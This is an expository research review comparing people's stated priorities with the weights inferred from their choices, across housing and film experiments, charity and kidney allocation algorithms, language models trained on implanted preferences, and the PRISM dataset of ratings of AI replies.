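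The choosers could also have used private knowledge they had before the task. A renter may have known for years that she can't sleep near a busy road. She would then report a large weight for traffic even if she noticed nothing about her own thinking as she chose. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, although they should have had better-developed theories about themselves. Observers who resembled their chooser in characteristics such as age and income did no better than other observers. The second check is weak, since people of the same age and income can differ in how easily noise wakes them.

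A chooser also knows where she looked, which the observers couldn't tell from the table they saw. The family doctors in Harries and colleagues' study seemed to know which information they paid attention to, and a renter who checked the kitchen in every pair could report doing so without knowing how much it swayed her. Researchers could measure how much of the gap this knowledge explains by showing some observers a recording of the chooser's eye movements.

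Other choosers may have made a rule. If a renter decides at the fifth pair to go by size from then on, she can report the rule because she remembers adopting it. No observer has this access to her decisions, but we learn little from it about people who choose by feel.

The procedure makes deliberate rules more likely because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, though not that they would have to describe them later. Participants who follow that instruction may notice more than they usually would. They may also choose differently, settling on a policy early and sticking to it, which would make them more consistent and easier to describe. People choosing a flat or a film at home get no such instruction. Morris and colleagues think that attention to one's own thinking may be what makes accurate reports possible, and they suggest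 testing whether guidance in it helps. A simpler experiment would leave the instruction out for half of the participants. Until someone does this, 0.80 is a fair estimate of how well people can report on choices when they are trying to notice how they choose, but it may be too high for other choices.

The researchers note as further limits that real options seldom come in tables and that an unlisted attribute may influence people without their noticing. They add that people might be less willing to report what drove their choice when choosing between other people, where prejudice can play a part.

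### Agreement within a person and across people

The correlations for schools (0.34 to 0.54) are not directly comparable with those for homes (0.75 and more). Cash and Oppenheimer calculated the school correlations across people for each attribute, whereas Morris and colleagues calculated the home correlations across attributes for each person.

Three renters show how far apart the answers can be. The weights are percentages for rent, size and a balcony, in that order.

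| | Stated weights | Inferred weights | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First renter | 55, 35, 10 | 65, 25, 10 | 0.95 |
| Second renter | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 1 |
| Third renter | 65, 25, 10 | 55, 35, 10 | 0.95 |

All three know that rent matters most to them and the balcony least, so their within-person correlations are nearly perfect. But from the top row of the table to the bottom, the stated weight for rent rises from 55 to 65 while the inferred weight falls from 65 to 55. The across-person correlation for rent is therefore −1, and an estate agent who used the stated weights to find who cared most about rent would pick the person who cared least.

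The within-person correlations are high because the renters have similar priorities. An agent who assumed weights of 60, 30 and 10 for every client, without asking any of them, would get correlations of at least 0.98 with each renter's inferred weights. That is higher than the first and third renters got with their own stated weights. A person can therefore have a high within-person correlation without knowing anything about how they differ from other people. The same problem came up with romantic partners, because nearly everybody wants someone loyal and funny.

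The opposite can happen too. Suppose the inferred weights of three other renters are (50, 20, 30), (55, 20, 25) and (60, 20, 20), and each reports 30 points too few for rent and 30 too many for size. The across-person correlation for rent is 1, because the order of the renters is right. But each renter's within-person correlation is negative, and each wrongly says that size matters more than rent.

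Researchers have run into the same difficulty with "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' and the people's answers, calculated across people for each question, averaged only 0.20. An earlier study of digital twins reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. Peng and colleagues prefer to calculate it across people because social scientists usually want to know things like who is more likely to buy a product.

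Peng and colleagues also measured how close the predictions were to the answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The twins scored 0.748, and the same model without any information about the person scored 0.734, so nearly all of the twins' accuracy came from general patterns in how people answer. The gap was larger for the across-person correlation, which was 0.20 for the twins and 0.08 for the model without personal information.

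Another analysis by Morris and colleagues comes closer to what Cash and Oppenheimer measured. It used a single regression to predict all participants' stated weights from their inferred weights, with a separate average level for each attribute. This should remove much of the agreement that arises because everyone cares more about some attributes than others. The standardised slopes were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. Among people who used more than one attribute, they were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. These slopes are close to the average correlations of about 0.5 that Cash and Oppenheimer got from stated percentages for homes and schools, although a standardised slope isn't the same as a correlation.

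Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the choice of statistic. The rest is hard to attribute to differences in self-knowledge, because the studies also differed in how well they measured weights. With 14 choices per person, even Cash and Oppenheimer's simulated people with perfect self-insight fell well short of a correlation of 1. Morris and colleagues' 100 choices allow a higher correlation. Their participants also chose between homes and films, and people may have clearer tastes in those than in schools described by seven mostly academic attributes.

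Which statistic is more useful depends on what someone wants to do with the weights. A district that wants to send safety information to the parents who care most about it needs the across-person statistic. An agent searching for one client needs to know how that client trades one attribute against another, so the within-person statistic is more suitable. The agent should still compare it with how well average weights would do, to tell whether asking the client was worth the trouble. The film experiment gives some reason to think that asking would be worthwhile. Its observers shared most people's ideas about what makes a film good and also saw 100 choices, but they scored only about 0.32.

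### Language models with implanted weights

A more decisive test of introspection would change someone's attribute weights in a way nobody could guess, then check whether her reports of those weights changed too. Morris and colleagues suggest doing this to people with subtle visual cues, which can alter how much an attribute affects a choice. Researchers have much more control with a language model, because they can train it to have whatever attribute weights they choose.

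Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), again including Adam Morris, did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 for each character, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. For each character, they worked out which option he or she would choose in 50 pairs, and they trained the models on the resulting 5,000 choices. The training material never included the weights.

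The models learned their new tastes well but not perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each character and inferred weights from those choices. The inferred weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers judged the models' answers against the inferred weights, because a model that had learned Macbeth's tastes slightly wrong should report the weights it was using. The exact weights the models used are therefore unknown, as in studies of people, but here the inferred weights can be checked against the random ones.

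In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice for each character and to give only the weights. Each conversation started afresh, so the models couldn't look back at their earlier choices. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights they used when choosing.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
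| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the untrained models' answers with the weights the trained models used. It shows that common sense about condos and refrigerators was almost no help. For the last row, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the characters as examples of good reports, then tested the models on the other half.

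Plunkett and colleagues write that the trained models are about as accurate as people, citing the 0.80 for homes. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the 0.80 is an average of within-person correlations, while the models' figures come from one correlation across all characters and attributes. Shared tastes aren't a problem here, since the weights were random, but the weights run from −100 to 100, so most of the correlation can come from getting their direction right. If a model always reported the right direction, such as whether Macbeth preferred high or low ceilings, but its reports held no information about how much each attribute mattered, it would still reach about 0.87. Getting the direction right in 81 per cent of cases would be enough for 0.54, and 93 per cent for 0.74. The people in the homes experiments presumably already knew that they wanted a better kitchen, so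 their scores depended more on how much they wanted it.

The extra training also improved accuracy on preferences that the researchers hadn't implanted. In this test, the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, based on what each would like. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models hadn't just learned to repeat the weights from their training. This test has weaker controls, though, because a model's general idea of what Jean Valjean would want may determine both its choices and its answers, just as shared theories can make people's explanations correct.

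Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they don't accept it as proof of introspection. They require that the model use information that isn't available in the question, and that it in some sense represent its own decision process and not merely run it. The random weights and separate conversations satisfy the first condition, but Plunkett and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish whether the model meets the second. Training on Macbeth's choices could also have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as that he dislikes high ceilings, and the model may look up that fact when asked without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues mention a similar possibility.

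Nisbett and Wilson similarly suggested that doctors and stockbrokers gave accurate self-reports because they remembered rules from their training. But the doctors had been taught those rules in words, whereas nobody had told the models their attribute weights. Any stored fact about the weights must therefore have come from the choices alone, which is remarkable whether or not it counts as introspection.

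Singh and colleagues are strict because a correct answer can come from a cruder ability than the one it seems to show. In earlier research, models could sometimes detect when an experimenter had altered the numbers inside the network while it processed a question. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed the original test often reported interference with their internal state in these trials too. They did no better when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, so apparently they could detect that something was odd but couldn't identify what it was.

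For a user who only wants to know what a model will favour, a stored fact is good enough as long as it matches the choices. It could stop matching if a company later trained the model on new choices and the stored fact didn't change with them. Researchers could test this by giving Macbeth a second set of random weights and measuring how quickly the model's reports change to match its new choices. A stored fact about Macbeth's tastes also wouldn't explain a single odd decision, such as picking a condo because it came first in the list.

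## Stating the rules for an algorithm that allocates scarce help

When a charity asks its volunteers how an algorithm should weigh poverty against driving distance, their answers decide which food pantry gets a delivery. If they misdescribe their priorities, the mistake affects other people, whereas a renter who misdescribes hers ends up in the wrong flat herself. Also, a volunteer who says that a pantry's size shouldn't count is proposing a rule, and may not be describing how she has chosen so far.

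### Two models of the same person

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that feed people in need. A dispatcher picks the organisation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. A fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives.

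Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) spent a year working with 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations to design an algorithm to allocate donations. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, number of clients, poverty in the clients' neighbourhood, weeks since the last donation and a few other attributes. The software used an additive model to infer from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute.

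In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to the levels of each attribute. They tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen people then judged another 50 to 100 pairs so that the software could estimate their weights again.

Fifteen people stayed to the end and compared their two models. The researchers drew both models as graphs without revealing which was which. They also went through 50 new pairs that the participant had judged, stopping wherever the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people said the model learned from their choices represented them better, and five picked the rules they had written. The table shows how many of the 50 new choices each model predicted correctly.

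| | Learned from choices | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 participants | 83% | 78% |
| A staff member who picked the learned model | 92% | 86% |
| A shelter director who picked his written rules | 90% | 76% |
| The volunteer whose learned model did worst | 56% | 80% |

Nearly everyone picked the model that seemed closer to their beliefs. Some thought the learned model balanced the attributes with more nuance, and some preferred its smooth scores to the abrupt steps in their own rules. Four of the five who chose their written rules felt that these included everything that mattered and nothing else. The learned models sometimes contained rules that people disagreed with, such as giving more points to larger organisations.

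The shelter director had a different reason. The learned model predicted his choices much better, but he didn't trust them. He thought a policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions, so he wanted to write a rule and accept its results.

The staff member in the table decided the other way. When she wrote rules, she gave priority to income and poverty, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She liked that her rules pushed her beyond operational thinking, but she ultimately judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may bring out idealistic beliefs, while comparing pairs may bring out realistic ones that take account of emotions and constraints.

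The ten-to-five result is weaker evidence for choices than it seems. Many of the learned models were built after the written rules and reflected what people had worked out while writing those rules. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, until writing rules led him to decide that size shouldn't matter. He then judged the new pairs with that in mind, so his learned model partly reflected his stated rule.

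The last row of the table is even stronger evidence for asking people to state their rules. The volunteer's learned model predicted her choices hardly better than chance, while her written rules predicted 80 per cent of them. Lee and colleagues noticed that the learned models did badly when participants said they applied their rules inconsistently. For such people, a stated rule may predict future choices better than past choices do.

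### Describing a method or recommending one

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney when two patients need it. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee writing the allocation rules. They discussed which attributes should count, then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained each choice. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

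The interviewers then described five ways of deciding. A person could go with their gut, pick the option they would regret least, pick the most satisfying one, apply if-then rules, or weight each attribute and add up the results. Most participants rated the last two as closest to what they had done, and many chose weighing as the best description. But when the interviewers asked about the weights, people could say only which attributes counted more than others. For example, a participant might rank a patient's chance of success above time on the waiting list but be unable to say whether it counted twice or five times as much.

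Participants' reasons for particular choices often didn't fit a weighted sum either. One considered whether someone had dependants but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Another looked first at years of life and considered dependants only if the years were close. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules of this kind. Asking them to divide 100 points among the attributes would have produced exact numbers without showing how they decided.

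Many participants also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues call this a limitation of their method. Their instructions encouraged the confusion by telling participants to keep in mind, as they made decisions, that they were also recommending rules for the future.

The difference still matters to anyone who uses the answers. Suppose a participant passes over a patient for being obese, then says that obesity should count for little because poverty or illness may have caused it. Her answer is wrong as a description of her choice, but it may be a sound recommendation. A hospital that dismissed her answer as an inaccurate self-description would lose the recommendation it needed.

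### Fairness among Democrats and Republicans

*Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) compared stated and inferred importance in a larger survey. Each of 747 Americans chose ten times which of two imaginary people should receive or lose a service. Depending on the group, the service was housing, help with college fees, life-saving treatment for Covid or a device to relieve pain. The imaginary people differed in eight attributes. Afterwards, respondents rated how important each attribute had been in their decisions, so here they were describing their own choices rather than stating a rule.

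Both parties put the same four attributes at the top, if health is left aside:

| Rank | Democrats, stated and inferred | Republicans, stated | Republicans, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Age | Criminal history |
| 2 | Children | Criminal history | Children |
| 3 | Criminal history | Children | Age |
| 4 | Occupation | Occupation | Occupation |

Across all eight attributes, the rank correlation between stated and inferred importance was 0.76 for Democrats and 0.55 for Republicans. Only the Democrats' correlation was statistically significant. Hannan and colleagues concluded that Democrats were better at identifying which attributes they had relied on.

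This is weak evidence of a difference between the parties. With only eight attributes, correlations of 0.76 and 0.55 could easily differ by chance. The sample also had nearly twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so the Republicans' inferred weights were probably noisier. Both sets of weights are group averages, so they don't measure any one respondent's self-insight.

The gap between stated and inferred importance was largest for health. Respondents in both parties said they had relied on it more than their choices implied, especially when the service could save a life. They may have named it because a responsible person ought to consider it, but the gap could also come from averaging across respondents. Suppose half of them give the treatment to the healthier patient 70 per cent of the time, because he is more likely to recover, and the other half favour the sicker patient just as often,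 because his need is greater. Everyone relies on health, but each patient gets the treatment half the time overall, so the inferred weight of health is zero.

Respondents also rated a person's political affiliation as unimportant, and it explained little of the variation in their choices. But Democrats gave almost 10 per cent more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans gave around 5 per cent more to fellow Republicans. An algorithm that learned from these choices would learn some of that favouritism, which few respondents would be likely to defend as a rule for allocating housing.

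### When the choices may be wrong

Researchers who study self-insight treat a stated weight as a description of how a person chooses, so if it doesn't match the person's choices, they count the statement as wrong. A weight that someone proposes for an allocation algorithm is more like a rule for how choices should be made, so a mismatch may be a reason to correct the choices instead.

Hannan and colleagues similarly recommend conjoint analysis for finding people's implicit preferences and direct ratings for finding the norms they endorse. But their experiment suggests that choices also reflect norms. Some respondents were asked which outcome was fairest, and others were asked only who should get the service. The wording made a significant difference for only one of the four services, help with college fees, so both groups seem to have been judging what was right. If so, a conflict between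 ratings and choices is one between a judgment about a principle and a judgment about a case, and neither is automatically better.

People's judgments about cases are unstable, which is one reason to trust the principle. In the two experiments of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 30 and 82 people allocated imaginary kidneys in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session repeated some pairs of patients. Keswani and colleagues, who reused two of those pairs, report that many people had changed their answers to the two, and that answers were less stable when people found the choice difficult. A patient's chance of a kidney shouldn't depend on which day someone considered the case, and a written rule prevents that.

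Choices can also reflect habits that nobody would propose as a policy. Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue favoured a fifth of the organisations, but Lee and colleagues thought this was unintentional. They suggested that dispatchers tended to remember, and so pick, places that had received food recently. An algorithm trained on the dispatch records could have learned the same pattern.

The researchers instead combined the 23 participants' models in a weighted vote and tested it on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20 per cent of the total, compared with 5 per cent when dispatchers allocated them. The median drive also fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results support careful judgment over habit. They don't show whether written rules work better than comparisons, because only five of the 23 models were written rules.

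The format of the choices can also create apparent preferences. In the Moral Machine experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should kill, and their answers implied that it should spare the young over the old and the rich over the poor. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this apparent preference for inequality came from making people choose between two victims. Many people prefer to treat everyone equally when that is an option. They can express this view directly by stating a weight of zero for wealth, but not by picking a victim.

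Stated support for treating people equally also depends on how the option is worded. When Bigman and Gray described it less favourably in their second study than in their first, support fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Paulo and Bigman later pointed out that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and proposed asking about impartiality instead. People who endorse the same principle may therefore want different decisions.

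The best argument for relying on choices is that people often state a principle before they have thought of the cases it will cover. One participant in the kidney interviews had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter. While comparing two patients, the participant realised that being able to work might indicate a better quality of life after the transplant, and began to take it into account. The participant's first answer was a considered opinion, but the participant had overlooked this reason. The food charity's staff member likewise noticed the practical importance of travel time when she considered specific deliveries.

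Stated and inferred weights may both be unfair even when they agree, and comparing them can't detect a problem they share. Hannan and colleagues' respondents said that race wasn't important and mostly ignored it in their choices. But they openly relied on criminal history, which the researchers warn would bring in racial inequality from the justice system.

### Showing people the conflict

A researcher can also show people where their rules and choices disagree and let them decide which to change. Philosophers call the goal reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgments about cases fit together. WeBuildAI followed this idea by having people alternate between comparing pairs and writing rules. The volunteer who had been inconsistent about size changed his later choices to fit his rule, while the staff member set her rules aside. In the kidney interviews, 4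 of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered while discussing it.

Neither study counted how often people gave up the rule and how often they gave up the choice, but *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) did so for lotteries. Participants saw six standard rules of rational choice, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, they said whether they wanted it used to make choices for them, which could affect their pay. They wanted this about 85 per cent of the time, but only about 10 per cent for rules the researchers had reversed to make them unappealing.

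Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers showed participants where their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, participants changed the choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

Later work suggests that this support for stated rules is less general than it looks. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that, for only two of the six rules, people were reliably more willing to correct choices that broke the standard rule than choices that broke its reversed version. One was the rule about A, B and C. The other was that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it after one of the others is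 removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they break the more complicated rules.

In the experiment reported in *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, people endorsed the rules less often than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, and more of those who had broken a rule dropped it and kept their choice. The procedure may also push people towards the rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both main ways of confronting people with conflicts between their rules and their choices involve some education or "preaching".

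Rules about lotteries also differ from weights for allocating kidneys or food. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted herself, so she has a good reason to change a choice. But if she gives working hours no weight and then favours the patient who could work, she may have found a reason that her rule left out. People will therefore probably give up stated weights more readily than rules of logic, though the lottery experiments can't confirm this.

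People's revisions may also depend on what they are told about themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) randomly told some participants that an AI had found they cared more about a patient's life expectancy, and others that they cared more about dependants. Participants then chose who should get an imaginary kidney in each of 20 pairs of patients, where one patient would live longer and the other had more dependants. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured the longer-lived patient 56 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for those told nothing about themselves. This difference was just short of statistical significance.

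In a further experiment, the same false statement raised the figure from 40 to 60 per cent when it supposedly came from expert psychologists, a clearly significant effect. The AI version raised it only to 45 per cent, which could have been chance. Statements about dependants had little effect in either experiment.

A designer who shows people a model and tells them "this is what you value" could therefore be changing their values instead of checking them. The risk may be smaller once people have formed their own views. In Chan and colleagues' first experiment, people made ten choices before hearing the false statement, and it had no detectable effect on their next ten. But that experiment also used simpler pairs and a milder statement, so the earlier choices may not explain the result. Participants in WeBuildAI had judged at least 40 pairs before they saw their models. They also compared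 two unlabelled models, which gave them less reason to accept either as the truth about themselves.

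## What people say they want from AI assistants and what they rate highly

Many AI assistants have a settings page where users can describe the answers they want, usually in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". Developers also train their models on people's ratings of particular answers. If a user's description conflicts with her ratings, an assistant that follows one will sometimes go against the other.

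PRISM, a public dataset, records both what people say they value in an AI's replies and how the same people rate actual replies. As Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries took part in late 2023. In a survey, they first used sliders to rate how important certain attributes of an AI's replies were to them, such as being "factual and informative". Most then held about six conversations with language models on topics they chose. Up to four different models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite reply had done on the same attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. These answers were only weakly related to the importance ratings from the survey.

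Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to find out why in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analysed seven of the attributes, using 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 replies from 21 models.

### Comparing replies to the same message

Ratings from different conversations are hard to compare, because some questions are harder to answer well and some people give high ratings to everything. Chen and colleagues therefore compared only replies to the same message. Suppose a participant asks how to store tomatoes and gives 50 points to a reply of 40 words and 70 points to one of 70 words. Neither her generosity nor the difficulty of the question can explain the 20-point gap, because both are the same for the two replies. Chen and colleagues used a regression over thousands of such comparisons to estimate how many points go with each property of a reply when the others stay the same. They also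 controlled for which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen. The method resembles policy capturing, except that nobody designed the replies to keep their properties unrelated.

The properties were twelve cues that software can measure in a text. Chen and colleagues designed seven of them to match the attributes in the survey. For example, they counted the numbers and capitalised words in a reply to measure how factual and informative it was. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length. The table shows some of the results, in rating points for a difference of one standard deviation between replies to the same message.

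| Cue | Matching attribute in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off sentences | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
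| Cautionary phrases | Safe | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, although the survey did not ask about it. The five cues that the survey did not cover together explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven cues meant to match it.

Longer replies have room for more useful content, and the regression can't fully separate that from length, so people may not have wanted length for its own sake. Kirk and colleagues had also told the models to stay within 50 words, and the median reply in the analysis had 57. People preferred somewhat longer replies when all of them were brief, but they may not prefer 700 words to 500.

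### Whether a stated priority changes a weight

Participants rated nearly all seven attributes as important. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 90 to helpfulness, 89 to factuality and 87 to good writing, but only 54 to reflecting their own values. To find out what each person cared about most, Chen and colleagues subtracted the person's average rating from each rating and divided by the standard deviation of the person's ratings. For example, someone who gives factuality 95, and whose seven ratings average 90 with a standard deviation of 5, has a relative priority of +1 for factuality. This part of the analysis excluded the 33 people who gave all seven attributes the same rating, because they had no relative priorities.

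The researchers then let the weight of each cue depend on the person's priority for the matching attribute:

weight for this person = average weight + priority effect × relative priority

If people reward what they say they want, the priority effect should be positive. The estimate was largest for helpfulness, at 0.69. The matching cue, similarity to the user's message, had an average weight of 3.69, so its weight is about 4.4 for someone with a relative priority of +1 and 3.0 for someone at −1. But with seven attributes tested, an effect of this size could be due to chance. The priority effect averaged 0.09 across all seven, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

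Noise in people's ratings of the replies can't explain this result. Such noise would pull a correlation towards zero, but it only makes the priority effect less certain. Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people differ in the weights they give the seven cues, and the standard deviations average about 1.7 rating points. If the importance ratings had tracked these differences perfectly, a one standard deviation increase in stated importance would have raised the weight by about 1.7 points. The actual increase was 0.11 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.06 between stated importance and weight. This estimate is rough, because the differences between people are hard to measure. People also rated importance only once, and noise in those ratings would lower the correlation. But even if half the variation in the importance ratings were noise, the corrected correlation would still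 be below 0.1.

### Perceived qualities and measurable cues

These results could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that the cues poorly measured what people had in mind. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The count of numbers and capitalised words, which was designed to measure factuality, barely predicted how factual participants found a reply, and the reply's length predicted it better. The count of cautionary phrases did not predict how safe participants found a reply.

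Chen and colleagues therefore measured the attributes in two further ways. The first combined all twelve cues, weighting each by how well it predicted participants' own judgments of an attribute, such as how factual a reply was. The second used other people's judgments of the model that wrote the reply, rather than the reply's text. The researchers randomly split the participants in half and averaged one half's judgments of how factual, safe or creative each model's replies were. They then checked whether people in the other half who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to models that scored well on it.

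| Measure of the attribute | Average priority effect, all three measures in one model | Average priority effect, each measure alone |
|---|---|---|
| One matching cue | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Mix of twelve cues | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | 0.93 |

People who said an attribute mattered more to them gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. When the researchers mismatched priorities and perceptions, for example by pairing one attribute's priority with perceptions of another, the average effect fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so the result wasn't simply due to demanding people liking good models.

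The effect was 1.50 for helpfulness and 1.43 for good writing, but only 0.17 for reflecting the user's values. This makes sense because people can largely agree on which model writes well, but a reply that reflects one person's values may offend another. Other people's perceptions are therefore a poor measure of how well a model reflects a user's values.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people state their priorities at a different level of description from the one researchers use to measure replies. In psychology's lens model of judgment, readers infer a quality such as informativeness from cues because they can't see it directly. Suppose a woman says she wants informative replies, finds the 70-word answer about tomatoes more informative than the 40-word one, and rates it higher. Her rating matches her stated priority, but an analyst who counts numbers and capitalised words may conclude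 that she ignores informativeness. She may not know that the answer's length made it seem informative, and if it did, she might also rate a padded reply highly.

On this account, people have good insight into the qualities they perceive but poor insight into what produces those perceptions. The reasons participants gave after each conversation fit this account. How much they said an attribute had mattered in a choice was closely related to how well they thought the reply had done on it (standardised association 0.55), but only weakly related to the matching cue (0.03) or to length (0.05). However, participants answered both sets of questions about the same reply, in similar words and in one sitting, so they may have repeated themselves.

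The comparison of the three measures is also weaker support for the account than it looks. Besides their level of description, other people's perceptions differ from the single cues in three ways. They are averaged over many raters, so they contain less noise. They describe a model rather than the particular reply. And they come only from judgments of replies that people had already picked as their favourites. There were also only 21 models, and those that did well on one attribute tended to do well on the others (the average correlation between attributes was 0.92).

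The mix of twelve cues was a fairer test because it was meant to reconstruct perceptions from each reply's own text. Its priority effect fell between the other two, but its difference from either could have been due to chance. The mix also reconstructed perceptions poorly. Its correlations with the perceptions of people outside the group used to build it ranged from 0.01 to 0.12.

Two of the single cues tracked, at least slightly, the perceptions they were meant to match: the absence of defects for good writing, and phrases such as "on the other hand" for covering several viewpoints. If poor cues were the whole problem, the priority effects should have been clearly larger for these two, but they were only 0.13 and 0.10. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a moderate effect, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation. An experiment could settle the question by varying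 independently checked qualities and measurable cues separately, and asking people about both beforehand.

A single slider rating may also miss how an attribute's importance to someone changes with the situation. Length counted for 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in those without a set theme, and it counted for more when the user's own message was longer.

### Asking for shorter answers

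PRISM invited open comments after each conversation, so participants could mention length in their own words. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests in these comments and found that 7 per cent of participants had asked at least once for shorter replies and 24 per cent for longer ones.

These requests predicted how much weight people gave length in their ratings. The researchers measured each person's requests as the share of her other conversations in which she asked for shorter replies minus the share in which she asked for longer ones. When this difference is one half, the weight of length drops from about 5.6 points to about 2.5. Requests from earlier conversations alone also predicted a lower weight, so people weren't merely describing ratings they had just given. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't detectably improve the prediction.

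Oddly, people's requests had no detectable relation to how strongly length counted in their ratings from the same conversation. This may be because someone can pick a long reply and then complain that it was too long, so that her rating favors length even as she asks for less of it. Her complaint would then predict her later ratings better than the ones she had just given.

The rules for detecting requests about length were also crude. An independent reader checked a sample of the comments and found that about a quarter of the requests the rules detected were not requests about length, and that the rules had missed many that were. Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules caught only about a fifth of all requests about length.

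A concrete request thus contained information that the abstract priorities lacked, which fits the level-of-description account. But timing could also explain the difference. People set the sliders before they had talked to any of the models, and about one in ten weren't familiar with language models at all. They wrote their comments after reading several replies. To show that concreteness makes the difference, researchers would have to ask some people about length and others about informativeness, all before any conversation.

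### Small gains from knowing the person

Developers may care more about whether stated or inferred weights help predict what a user will like than about why the two differ. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two replies to the same message a participant would rate higher. A model trained on other participants' ratings, with no personal information about the participant, was right for 65.8 per cent of pairs. The table shows how various additions changed that figure.

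| Change to the forecast | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments on length and other cues | +0.13 |
| Add which models the person had liked in other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with other people's perceptions of the models | +0.02 |
| Add cue weights estimated from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with the cues | −0.23 |
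| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better model, still without personal information | +1.11 |

Neither people's stated priorities nor the weights inferred from their own ratings improved forecasts much. The best personal information improved about one forecast in 800, compared with about one in 90 for the better general model.

The inferred weights failed even though people do seem to differ. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight of length varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.17, around an average of 0.23. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies. But a few conversations with four replies each are far too few to identify these people. When the researchers estimated the weights separately from each half of a person's conversations, the two sets correlated at 0.02 on average. The same test on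 simulated raters with stable differences of the estimated size gave a correlation of no more than 0.04.

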